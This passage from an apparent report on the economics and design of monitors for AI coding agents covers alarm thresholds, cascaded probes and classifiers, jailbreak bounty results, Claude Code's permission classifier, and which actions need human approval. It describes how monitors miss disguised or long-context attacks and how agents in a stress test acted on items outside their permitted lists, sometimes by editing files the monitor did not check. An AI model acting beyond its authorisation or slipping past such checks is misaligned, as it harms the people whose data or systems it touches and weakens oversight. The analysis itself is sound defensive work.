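The chance of harm depends on the base rate and on what the monitor has observed. The evidence ratio measures how strongly an observation points to harm. If a risk score of 80 is 50 times as common among harmful actions as among harmless ones, its evidence ratio is 50. In terms of this ratio, Bayes' rule becomes

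chance of harm ÷ chance of no harm = evidence ratio × harmful share ÷ harmless share

where the two shares are the proportions of all actions that are harmful and harmless. Putting this into the first condition gives the threshold rule. The monitor should raise an alarm when

evidence ratio > (harmless share × cost of a false alarm) ÷ (harmful share × cost of a miss)

At the made-up company, the right-hand side is (0.9999 × $2) ÷ (0.0001 × $10,000), or about 2. Evidence with a ratio of 2 doubles the chance of harm from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000, which is the break-even point for a two-minute review.

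The rule also explains why the sensitive setting loses money. Its extra alarms cover 10.4% of all harmful actions and 8.1% of all harmless ones, so their evidence ratio is only 1.28. That ratio is an average, so a setting between the two might flag only the most suspicious of these actions at a reasonable cost.

Small changes to the inputs can reverse the choice. The sensitive setting would pay for itself if two actions in 10,000 were harmful instead of one, which would lower the threshold to 1, or if a false alarm cost less than about $1.28.

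A false alarm can cost much less than that if no person has to look at it. Anthropic's system gives the agent a reason for each refusal, and the agent usually finds another way, so a false alarm leads to one retry. But the system calls in a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in total. With a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, an agent would reach 20 refusals after about 235 harmless actions.

False alarms can also do direct damage. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) considers a monitor that inserts a marker of low confidence into a model's reasoning when it suspects a mistake. The marker can help a model that has gone wrong, but it can also push a correct one off course. The intervention improves accuracy overall only if

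share of alarms that are real > damage from a false alarm ÷ (damage from a false alarm + gain from a real one)

If a false alarm costs as much as a real one saves, more than half of the alarms must be real. If a false alarm costs $2 and a real one saves $10,000, as at the made-up company, one real alarm in 5,000 is enough. So a monitor that is far too noisy for one use can work well for another.

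### When one miss could cost millions

If a miss cost $10 million, the made-up company's threshold would fall from 2 to 0.002. The sensitive setting's ten extra catches would prevent about $104 million in losses for $162,000 of review, but that setting would still flag too few actions. Reviewing all the remaining actions would cost another $1.8 million and could prevent $66 million in losses, so the company should have people review every action or stop letting agents take such actions.

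Real losses are usually a mix of small and large. Suppose most harmful actions cost $2,000, but one in 2,000 costs $10 million. The average loss is then about $7,000, and the strict setting is better. If one in 500 costs $10 million, the average rises to about $22,000, and the sensitive setting is better.

The company's own records will hardly help it decide between these possibilities. Its agents take about 190 harmful actions a year. If one in 500 of those actions causes a disaster, the company has a 68% chance of getting through a year without one. If the rate is one in 2,000, the chance is 91%. It would take several years without a disaster to change the company's estimate much, and by then the agents and their work would have changed.

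The company can calculate the average loss above which the extra review is worth its cost, here $15,600, and ask whether the true average could plausibly be higher. If it could, the company might pay for the review as insurance, especially if it could not survive a $10 million loss. But anyone can justify any amount of checking by imagining a large enough disaster, so people who argue from extreme losses should explain how an agent could cause one and what else would have to fail.

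### What computer security learned about false alarms

Computer security researchers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer network with a million log records and two intrusions a day. Each intrusion leaves traces in ten records, so the base rate is two in 100,000. If a detector caught every intrusion and had a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, 58% would still be real. But at a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real, even if the detector caught every intrusion.

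Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits a detector's usefulness more than the ability to recognise attacks. When he compared published test results with his requirement, several detectors had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, although a few came close to meeting it.

His standard is much stricter than the made-up company's cost rule, which accepts thousands of false alarms per catch. He thought that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would learn to ignore every alarm, even with time to investigate each one. If he is right, each false alarm also makes the officer more likely to ignore a real one, and the $2 in the formula is too low.

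The evidence for that view was indirect. Axelsson found no experiments on security staff and relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. He also described his base rates as subjective. The arithmetic is sound for any base rate, but each company has to measure the point at which people stop paying attention.

Security teams can wait for more evidence before deciding whether to act on an alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes rules for how long to wait. If the strict monitor raised two independent alarms about the same action, the chance of harm would rise from 2% to about 81%. But two alarms from one monitor are rarely independent, and waiting doesn't help if the first action has already destroyed the data.

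### What happens to drug alerts in hospitals

Many hospitals use software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions, such as two drugs that interact badly. Doctors can override most of these warnings, and usually do. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a review of 44 studies that has not yet passed peer review, estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of interaction alerts. An earlier review of 16 articles, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), put the figure at 90%.

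*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that software at two Saudi hospitals produced 4.4 million alerts for 5.1 million prescribed medications, and staff overrode 95% of the alerts. For inpatients, the software produced more than three alerts for every medication ordered.

A doctor may be right to override an alert, for example when the patient has taken both drugs safely for years. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which the share of overrides that experts judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. The share was at least 63.4% for allergy alerts, but ranged from zero to 95% for drug interaction alerts. A high override rate may therefore reflect either habit or good judgement, as may the high approval rates for coding agents'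 requests.

The evidence of harm is more limited. Only five of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed examined harm from inappropriate overrides, though all five reported an increase in harm. O'Sullivan and colleagues also found only five studies that assessed what happened to patients.

Hospitals have tried ranking alerts by severity. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* found that mandatory alerts at one hospital stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, while warnings stopped 54.2% and reminders stopped 1%. The mandatory alerts may have worked partly because they were hard to override, so the figures do not prove that doctors read them more carefully. The hospital showed its staff more than 52,000 reminders to stop 517 prescriptions, and an alert that people almost never act on is an obvious candidate for removal.

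These override rates should not be used to predict how people will treat alarms about AI agents, because a doctor knows the patient and chose the prescription, while someone reviewing an agent's action may know little about the task.

### How to measure misses nobody noticed

The false-alarm rate is fairly easy to measure because nearly all actions are harmless and the company can review what the monitor flags. The miss rate is harder to measure because a missed action looks like any other action that passed.

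Anthropic's 17% miss rate comes from 52 real cases. Each entered the test because an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the test leaves out harm that nobody noticed. With so few cases, the true rate for actions of this kind could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The strict and sensitive settings differ by only about five cases. If they had differed by nine, each extra catch at the made-up company would have cost less than $10,000, and the sensitive setting would have been the better choice.

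**Planted cases** provide a larger sample. The company writes harmful actions, or collects real ones from elsewhere, and runs them through the monitor without carrying them out, much as Anthropic showed fake dangerous commands to its human testers. The number of cases needed is roughly

planted cases = 4 × m × (1 − m) ÷ d²

where m is the expected miss rate and d is the acceptable margin of error. For a miss rate of about 17%, the company needs about 230 cases to get within five percentage points and 1,400 to get within two. An automated monitor can process that many cheaply.

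It is hard to make planted cases resemble real harm. Anthropic's monitor missed 17% of the real cases but only 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. A test can also be much harder than everyday work. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test by researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich, in which the same product missed 81% of harmful actions and flagged 19.8% of harmless ones. The researchers varied how clear the instructions were and how much damage the action could do. They also counted errors by the whole system, which lets agents edit files inside a project without the monitor checking the edits. A miss rate is therefore meaningful only with a description of the cases used to measure it.

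Monitors need to be tested separately on new kinds of attack. In a US military-funded evaluation that Axelsson discusses, detection rates fell sharply when testers used attacks that were new to the detectors. A company that keeps testing its monitor on the cases it used for tuning will overestimate how well the monitor works.

**Audits of unflagged actions** can find problems that nobody thought to plant. A person reviews a random sample of what the monitor let through. But at the strict setting, only 17 of about 996,000 unflagged actions are harmful, or one in 58,600. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the company needs a sample of about

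audited actions = 3 ÷ share of unflagged actions that are harmful

which comes to 176,000 actions, nearly 5,900 hours of review and $350,000. Even then, finding one or two misses would give only a rough estimate of the rate.

A small audit that finds no harmful actions proves little. If the company reviewed 1,000 unflagged actions and all were harmless, up to three in 1,000 of the rest could be harmful, or about 3,000 in the whole million. An audit of this size would reveal a monitor that had failed completely, but it would not show whether a working one was good or mediocre. The same limit applies to false alarms. One of the detectors Abbasi and colleagues tested raised none on 825 harmless sessions, yet its true false-alarm rate could have been as high as 0.4%. At the made-up company's base rate, that would mean about 52 false alarms for every true alarm.

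Auditors can find more misses in the same hours by concentrating on actions that scored just below the threshold. At the made-up company, the 81,000 actions that only the sensitive setting flags contain about ten of the 17 misses. Finding one of them with 95% probability takes about 23,000 reviews instead of 176,000. The company should still sample some low-scoring actions at random, because the most worrying misses are those the monitor scores as perfectly safe. When it combines the results, it must weight each group by its size. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* shows how an unrepresentative sample limits a result. Experts judged 68.2% of 496 drug-alert overrides appropriate, but all of them came from the 62 providers who overrode alerts most often, so the figure does not describe the average provider.

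**Independent reports** offer a cheaper way to check what a monitor misses. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI's internal monitor covered tens of millions of coding sessions in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. This is encouraging, but employees are most likely to report obvious misbehaviour, which a monitor is also most likely to catch.

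If the two sources were independent, their overlap would show how much both had missed. Suppose the made-up company's monitor finds 40 harmful actions, employees find 20, and ten appear on both lists. The monitor caught half of what employees found, so the company would estimate that the monitor's 40 are half of all harmful actions, for a total of 80. If both tend to notice the same obvious cases, the true total is higher than 80 and the monitor catches less than half.

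## Building cheap automated monitors in stages

Having a capable language model read every action carefully is expensive, and a quick check by a simpler system is less accurate. To ease this tradeoff, developers use a staged monitor, or cascade, in which a cheap monitor checks every action and an expensive one checks only the actions the first one flags.

### From fixed rules to full language models

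The cheapest monitors are fixed rules, such as a list of forbidden commands or a pattern that matches passwords. They cost almost nothing to run and always treat the same text the same way. That consistency is also their weakness, because a command that the user asked for in one session can be disastrous in another.

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested a set of 847 rules on records of coding agents, some of which went beyond their task by, for example, stealing data or destroying files. The rules flagged 86% of these rogue runs, but more than three-quarters of the alerts came before the agent had done anything wrong, so the rules were reacting to harmless code. The alert came within three steps of the first violation in only 23% of the rogue runs they flagged, about the same as the 24% expected from alerts at random times. Detectors that judged the meaning of an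 action did about four times as well. Language models wrote the test runs, which are tidier than real logs, so the exact percentages may not carry over to real agents. But a monitor that fires often on harmless code will flag many harmful runs by accident, and its catch rate will make it look better than it is.

A probe is a very small classifier that reads the internal activations of the model it monitors. Activations are the numbers a language model computes at each layer as it processes text. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates

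chance of harm = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of activations, w gives each one a weight, b is a constant, and the function σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. Developers train the probe by adjusting w and b until it separates harmful examples from harmless ones.

Probes need little extra compute because they reuse activations the monitored model has already produced. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a linear probe on all the layers of Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized Google model, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Passing the same token through a separate model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations, or 21,000 times as many. Using a probe requires access to the activations, so a company that rents its model through a vendor's interface usually has to rely on the vendor to build one.

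A small classifier is a language model, smaller than the one it monitors, that developers train to sort text into allowed and not allowed. It needs only text, so a company can use it with any agent whose actions the company can record. It costs much more than a probe but less than a full language model with written instructions.

A full language model can assess a whole conversation and explain its decision. In the Google DeepMind paper *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) warn that using a model as capable as the one being watched to monitor every interaction could double the cost. At the made-up company, that would add another $0.02 per action.

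| Monitor | What it reads | Cost per check | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | The text of a command | Almost nothing | Cannot take the user's request into account |
| Probe | The monitored model's activations | Almost nothing once trained | Can fail on kinds of input missing from its training |
| Small classifier | The conversation or action | A fraction of the agent's running cost | Less accurate on hard cases |
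| Full language model | The conversation or action, with written instructions | Up to the agent's own running cost | Expensive, and slow if it reasons before deciding |

### What a second stage saves and what it loses

The average cost of a staged monitor is

cost per action = cost of first stage + share escalated × cost of second stage

Suppose the made-up company's second stage costs $0.02 per check, its first stage costs a third of that, and the first stage escalates 10% of actions. The monitor then costs $0.0067 + 0.10 × $0.02, or about $0.0087 per action, which is 43% of what it would cost to run the second stage on every action. The first stage accounts for 77% of that $0.0087, so making it cheaper would save much more than escalating fewer actions. If the first stage were a nearly free probe that escalated 5.5% of actions, the monitor would cost about $0.0011 per action.

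The company pays for this saving with extra misses. An action is stopped only if both stages flag it, so the two stages' error rates combine in opposite ways:

false-alarm rate = f₁ × f₂

miss rate = m₁ + (1 − m₁) × m₂

In these formulas, f₁ and m₁ are the first stage's false-alarm and miss rates, and f₂ and m₂ are the second stage's rates on the actions the first stage escalates. If each stage wrongly flags 10% of the harmless actions it sees and misses 10% of the harmful ones, the combined false-alarm rate is 1% and the combined miss rate is 19%. A company has to measure f₂ and m₂ on escalated actions because these actions look more suspicious than average and are harder to judge.

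The second stage checks only what the first stage flags, so it can't catch anything the first stage misses. Developers therefore set the first stage to flag too much. This adds little expense because a false alarm at that stage triggers only one more automated check.

At the made-up company, however, the saving on computing hardly matters. Its agents cause an expected loss of $1 per action, so a $0.02 check of every action would pay for itself if it prevented 2% of the harm. Staging matters far more to a service that handles a huge number of requests, almost none of them harmful. The company would benefit from a second stage mainly because fewer false alarms would reach a person. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4% saves $0.16 of review per action, eight times the $0.02 cost of running a full language model on every action.

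### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have the best-documented record of falling costs. They protect Claude models against jailbreaks, which get a model to give help it would normally refuse. The main concern is help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developers write rules for what is and isn't allowed (the "constitution"), have a language model generate examples from them, and train classifiers on those examples.

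The first system, from 2025, used one classifier for the user's messages and another for the model's answers. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also added 23.7% to computing costs and made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless queries.

Later testing revealed attacks that the two classifiers missed because each checked only part of the conversation. Cunningham and colleagues replaced them with an exchange classifier, which checks the model's answer together with the user's message. The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than a rebuilt version of the first system. They then placed a smaller classifier in front of an updated exchange classifier, and later replaced the smaller classifier with a probe.

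Anthropic paid people to find weaknesses in each version, with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. Testers tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as serious if it got answers to more than five of them in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost relative to the rebuilt first system | Share of real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found | Test queries |
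|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for messages and answers (rebuilt) | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The costs fit the formula for staged monitors well. In the third system, the first stage costs about a third as much as the second and escalates about 10% of traffic, so the monitor should cost 43% as much as its second stage alone. The probe-led system escalates 5.5% and should cost 5.5% as much. That is about an eighth of the third system's figure, which matches the eightfold saving the researchers report. The probe-led system costs about one-fortieth as much as the original exchange classifier, but part of that saving comes from a newer, more efficient exchange classifier, which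 accounts for a threefold saving by itself.

Anthropic estimates that guarding Claude Opus 4 with the final system would take roughly 1% more computing. The same classifier would add a smaller percentage to the cost of a more expensive model.

The probe needed two adjustments to work well on answers as the model writes them. Its score is averaged over neighbouring tokens, so one odd word cannot trigger an alarm. Training also gives most weight to the points where the probe is most confident of harm, so that it does not learn to flag the innocent openings of many harmful conversations. When the probe escalates an exchange, the final score is a weighted average of the probe's score (55%) and the classifier's (45%). In tests on about 7,000 saved exchanges, this combination stopped more attacks than either part alone, partly because the probe's and classifier's mistakes were less alike than those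 of two classifiers. The researchers chose the weights on the same exchanges they used for the test, which makes the result look slightly better than it should, although an equal split did almost as well.

Most of the reduction in refusals came before the new design. The rate fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the rebuilt first system refused only 0.073% of real traffic. The probe-led system also refused slightly more than the version with a small classifier in front. The 0.05% figure, or one query in 2,000, comes from a month-long trial in December 2025 that ran the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic to see what it would flag.

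The robustness figures are encouraging but rest on very few discoveries. Even if the probe-led system were no stronger than the rebuilt first one, testers would have found this few weaknesses by chance about one time in seven. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the rewards and half of the questions during the programme. In more than 1,700 hours of trying, no tester in the programme got the probe-led system to answer all eight questions in the required detail. Nobody in the programme fully defeated the version with a small classifier in front either, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

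The tests measure how much work a determined person needs to find a weakness, so they don't give a miss rate, the share of harmful requests that gets through. Effort is arguably the better measure for a safeguard against rare, skilled attackers, but it can't be used directly in the made-up company's formula.

### Google DeepMind's probes on Gemini

Google DeepMind's January 2026 paper gives miss and false-alarm rates for many kinds of input. Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in user inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast, mid-priced Google model. The task is hard because defenders ask similar questions, such as how a famous break-in worked. The work informed probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

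The selected probe passes activations from the middle of the model through a small neural network that scores each token. It averages the scores over every stretch of ten tokens, giving more weight to tokens that seem relevant, and outputs the highest average. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model monitor.

The researchers compared monitors using a single weighted average of their error rates. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a miss, because attacks are very rare and a service that often blocked normal requests would be unusable. The selected probe had a weighted error of 2.64%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, given written instructions to act as a monitor, had 2.04%, and the cheaper Flash-Lite had 3.71%.

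A cascade did better than either the probe or Flash alone. It allows a request if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper threshold, and sends anything in between to Flash. Error was lowest when it sent about 8% of cases to Flash. A cascade costing about one-fiftieth as much as Flash still did better than Flash alone. Because the probe is almost free, this implies that Flash handled only around 2% of the work. The uncertainty ranges are wide and overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

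This design also avoids part of the usual drawback of staging. When the probe scores a request as clearly harmful, the system flags it without sending it to Flash, so Flash cannot reverse that result. This also means Flash cannot correct the probe's most confident false alarms.

The older probe designs failed badly on long inputs. The researchers trained their probes mostly on short prompts, then tested them on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens that each contained a short harmful request among large amounts of ordinary code.

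| Monitor | Misses on short attacks | Misses on long attacks | False alarms on long harmless inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe that averages over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, which weights tokens by relevance | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Probe that takes the highest-scoring tokens | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Selected probe, highest average over ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
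| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

When a probe's scores are averaged over a very long input, a short harmful passage has almost no effect on the result. Using only the highest single scores can cause false alarms, because a few of 900,000 harmless tokens will look suspicious by chance. The selected probe avoids both problems by using short windows. An attention probe also handled long inputs well when trained on them, but that made training 22 times as expensive.

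Coding agents often work through long sessions and read many files, so a company that tested its monitor only on short examples could miss a failure like this one. Solving the length problem still left other weaknesses. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several messages and 42% of attacks that another model had disguised, while Flash missed 14% and 21%. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do little to reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

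### Claude Code's two-stage permission check

The strict and sensitive settings in the threshold example come from Claude Code's "auto mode", which Anthropic described in March 2026. Its monitor is a cascade that checks actions instead of conversations. The sensitive setting used only the first stage, and the strict setting used both.

Auto mode allows many actions without sending them to the classifier. It always allows a fixed list of tools that cannot change anything, such as tools for reading and searching files. It also allows the agent to edit files inside the project folder, because checking every edit would slow down ordinary coding and developers can review and undo edits with version control. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder go to the classifier.

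Both stages use the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with nearly the same instructions. The first stage answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons in writing before deciding. This saves computation because the model writes out its reasoning only for flagged actions. The second stage can also reuse almost all the computation the first stage used to read the session.

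The second stage dismisses about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, which lowers the false-alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. It also dismisses 11% of the harmful actions that the first stage had caught, which raises the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. The false-alarm rates come from 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, but the miss rates come from only 52 cases, so the true miss rate after both stages could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

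In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as authorised by the user. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent might overwrite the project's shared history. The request is related to the action but doesn't clearly authorise it. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no change that helped more than it hurt.

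The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. This keeps the explanations from swaying the classifier toward a bad decision, and keeps malicious text in a file or web page from reaching it. In tests, adding the withheld material made the classifier worse at catching agents that overstepped. But without it, the classifier can't determine whether an agent that cancels job "abc123" looked up the name or made it up.

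### Why an independent test found 81% misses

The much higher miss rate of 81% mentioned earlier comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 128 prompts for four routine jobs: deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. Each prompt had a list of items the agent was allowed to act on and a list it had to leave alone. In a typical prompt, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when similar jobs belong to other people or other tickets.

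The agents attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them affected items outside the permitted list. Auto mode stopped 27 of those 142 and let 115 (81%) through. The uncertainty range for that share, about 74% to 87%, is far above Anthropic's range of 9% to 30%, so small samples cannot explain the difference.

Part of it comes from the unchecked file edits, which made up 93 of the 253 actions. Of these edits, 51 were unsafe. For example, when an agent could not find the usual command for cancelling a job, it opened the file that listed the jobs and deleted the entry. Ji and colleagues see this as the agent using the tool it had, rather than trying to evade the check.

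| Actions counted | Unsafe actions let through | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that the classifier checked | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| The 93 file edits that it did not check | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

Even among the actions it checked, the classifier missed 70%, so the unchecked edits explain only about 11 points of the 64-percentage-point gap between the two studies. Most of the gap comes from the choice of cases. Each of Anthropic's 52 cases had seemed wrong to someone. The stress test deliberately placed permitted and forbidden items side by side, so the right answer often depended on who owned a job or which ticket it belonged to. A classifier that cannot see the agent's search results may be unable to determine either.

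The two studies also define harm differently. In the stress test, any action on an item outside the permitted list is unsafe, regardless of the damage it does. The setting was also artificial. In a real company, deleting an entry from a local list might not cancel the job, although in some systems such files do control live infrastructure. Agents relied most on these list edits in the task of deleting stored files, which produced 78 of the 115 misses. Without that task, the miss rate would have been 64%.

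Other weaknesses of the test matter less. A language model labeled each action safe or unsafe, and a human checker agreed in 44 of 50 sampled cases. Reversing all six disputed labels would lower the miss rate only to 79.6%. The researchers tested one agent model and ran each prompt once, in April 2026, so later versions may do better or worse.

The researchers say that their figure and Anthropic's are not directly comparable, and treat the gap as evidence of how much results depend on the work. If a quarter of the harmful actions at a company resembled those in the stress test and the rest resembled Anthropic's 52, the check would miss about a third of them. The check does better still on obvious dangers, missing 11% of the planted commands in Anthropic's comparison with human testers.

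Auto mode also did little to make the ambiguous tasks end safely overall. Agents completed 32.8% of them safely with it and 29.7% with no permission checks at all, a difference of about four tasks. It helped most with restarting services, where it blocked unauthorised restarts of live systems. When the stakes were higher, the classifier blocked more actions overall, which lowered its miss rate from 88% to 75% but raised its false-alarm rate from 9% to 35%.

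The gap in coverage seems to have lasted. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which compares several ways of approving agents' commands, notes that in a later version the classifier still doesn't check file operations that auto mode already allows inside the working folder. The gap affects more people now that auto mode is the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

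### How much of the cost objection remains

For narrow harms that a developer can define in advance, computing is no longer the main cost of monitoring. Weapons-related requests are the clearest case, because written rules can describe most of what is forbidden and whether a request is allowed seldom depends on who is asking. An extra 1% on the computing bill is a weak reason not to monitor, and even doubling the bill might be acceptable for an agent whose mistakes are expensive.

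At the made-up company, the staged monitor, at the $0.0087 per action calculated above, and human review of the 0.4% of harmless actions it wrongly flags would together cost less than $0.02 per action. If the monitor missed 17% of harmful actions and reviewers recognised the rest, it would prevent $0.83 of expected loss per action. If it missed 30%, the pessimistic end of the range, it would still prevent $0.70.

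With the error rates from the stress test, the same monitor would lose money. For each action, it would prevent only $0.19 of loss and send reviewers false alarms costing $0.40. It would break even only if harm were about twice as common, at around one action in 4,800. The computing bill would hardly change, and the monitor would be expensive because of the time people spend on alarms it cannot settle and the harm it lets through.

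Some gaps in coverage are deliberate. The made-up company might leave file edits out because an agent may make hundreds of them in a session, and sending each one to the classifier would add delay and extra false alarms. The cost of computing is a weaker reason, since it would be about a cent per edit. Other gaps are accidental. Cunningham and colleagues found during testing that software bugs could let attacks past a classifier that worked correctly, and they recommend testing the whole system end to end.

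The price per token leaves out the recurring cost of handling unfamiliar inputs. A probe reads the activations of one model, so developers have to retrain and retest it when they replace that model. They also have to keep looking for kinds of input missing from the training examples, such as long prompts in the case of Gemini's probes, and producing examples of those inputs takes expert labour. A large developer can spread this expense over billions of requests, but a company with 50 agents would probably do better to use a vendor's monitor and focus on testing it with examples from its own work.

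More compute helps least with disputed cases. A larger model might reason better about whether "clean up the PR" permits an agent to overwrite shared history, but the user may not have thought about it. The agent could ask a short question about what the user wants, which may be easier to answer than a prompt about a command. But each question uses some of the attention that the automatic check was meant to save.

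## Deciding which actions to check, and when

Even if a cheap monitor reads every action, people can review only a small share. A company therefore has to decide which actions a person should see and whether the agent must wait for that person's answer. Both choices depend on what harm an action could do and whether anyone could repair it.

### Sorting actions by what could go wrong

When deciding whether to check an action, a company should consider how much harm it could do. The worst plausible result matters as well as the average one, because a clean-up command that does no harm 999 times may delete a customer database the next time. The company should also consider whether anyone could undo the harm and would notice it in time. An engineer can restore an overwritten file but cannot retrieve customer data from a stranger who has copied it. If the agent hasn't done the same kind of thing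 before in the same system, the company has no record to judge by. It also matters who would bear the loss. A developer who loses a morning's work chose to use the agent, but a customer whose records it deletes did not, and may never learn what happened.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, uses a similar list. It asks organisations to require human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, outlier behaviour, and anything that crosses a boundary the user has set (described in Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026, a companion report on agents published with the 2026 Singapore Consensus). User-set boundaries are a useful addition because a user may know that an ordinary-looking folder holds the only copy of something important.

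A company could score each action on every question and add up the scores, but then three harmless answers could hide one disastrous one. Asking questions in a fixed order avoids this:

1. Does the agent need to be able to do this at all? If not, remove the ability.
2. Could the action cause a serious loss that nobody could undo in time? If so, a person approves it first. The bar for "serious" should be lower when the loss would fall on outsiders.
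3. Could it cause a loss that someone could undo? If so, it goes ahead after an automatic check, and people review a sample later.
4. If none of these applies, the company only logs the action.
5. Is the action new or unusual for this agent? If so, treat it one level more strictly until there is a record to judge by.

Here is how five actions of a coding agent might come out.

| Action | Possible loss | Can anyone undo it? | New or routine? | Who is affected? | Check |
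|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a source file | Almost none | Nothing to undo | Routine | Nobody | Log only |
| Editing a file in the project folder | A bug or some lost work | Yes, from version control | Routine | The developer | Automatic check, then a sample of audits |
| Sending changes to the team's shared code | Half a day of colleagues' time | Usually | Routine | The whole team | Automatic check, then a larger sample |
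| Installing an unfamiliar software package | Stolen passwords or data | The installation, but not the theft | New | Anyone whose data the agent can reach | Human approval |
| Deleting records from a live database | Lost customer data, a service failure | Only back to the last backup | Rare | Customers | Human approval |

Installing the package is the easiest of these actions to misjudge. An engineer can remove it in a minute but cannot recall anything it has already sent out, so the company should rate the action by the permanent harm it could do.

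An action's risk depends as much on its target as on the type of action. Deleting rows from a disposable copy of a database is about as risky as editing a project file. Reading a file of passwords is riskier than reading source code, especially if the agent has network access. Sorting actions only by the tool they use misses these differences, as the unchecked file edits in the stress test by Ji and colleagues showed.

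Some commercial agents already have tiers like these. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, asks the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences, according to Bengio and colleagues. On sensitive sites such as email, it works only while the user watches, and it refuses some high-risk tasks.

### Blocking an action or reviewing it later

Blocking makes the agent wait until someone has checked the action, while later review lets the action take effect at once. Both use the same two minutes of a reviewer's time, so the extra cost of blocking is the delay. If a request at the made-up company waits eight minutes and the review takes two, the agent loses ten minutes, worth $1 at the $0.10 a minute assumed earlier. For a one-off fault, blocking is worth that extra cost when

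chance of harm × share caught × loss × share of the loss nobody could undo > cost of the delay

Suppose reviewers catch 80% of the harmful actions they see, slightly more than in any of the experiments described earlier. For an average action, the left-hand side is at most 0.0001 × 0.8 × $10,000 = $0.80, so blocking would not be worth the delay even if all the harm were permanent. For a type of action that does harm once in 1,000 times, the left-hand side can reach $8, and blocking is worth the delay if more than an eighth of the loss would be permanent.

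The cost of delay also depends on the time of day. If an agent requests approval at midnight and gets an answer at eight in the morning, the delay costs $48, unless the agent has other work to do. The company could schedule risky work for office hours instead of dropping the approval requirement.

Reviewing an action afterwards can reduce losses only if someone can reverse the damage or stop the same fault from happening again. If an agent publishes a customer list through a mistake it will never repeat, a review the next day comes too late to prevent the leak. The review may still help the company warn its customers and work out who was responsible.

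Waiting for approval before a reversible action has little benefit. OpenAI has proposed giving users an "action ledger", a record of what the agent did on their behalf. Bengio and colleagues describe it as a way to audit the agent without the delay of approving each step.

A company can sometimes delay an action's effect without delaying the agent. For example, outgoing emails can sit in a queue for ten minutes, and deleted records can stay in a bin for 30 days. This works only if someone reviews the action before the delay ends and the agent's next steps don't depend on the email having been sent or the records erased. A bin can also create a legal problem if it keeps data that a customer has asked the company to erase.

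### What a sample of audits can find

Suppose the company audits a random share *a* of actions, auditors recognise a share *c* of the faults they see, and a fault occurs *n* times. Then

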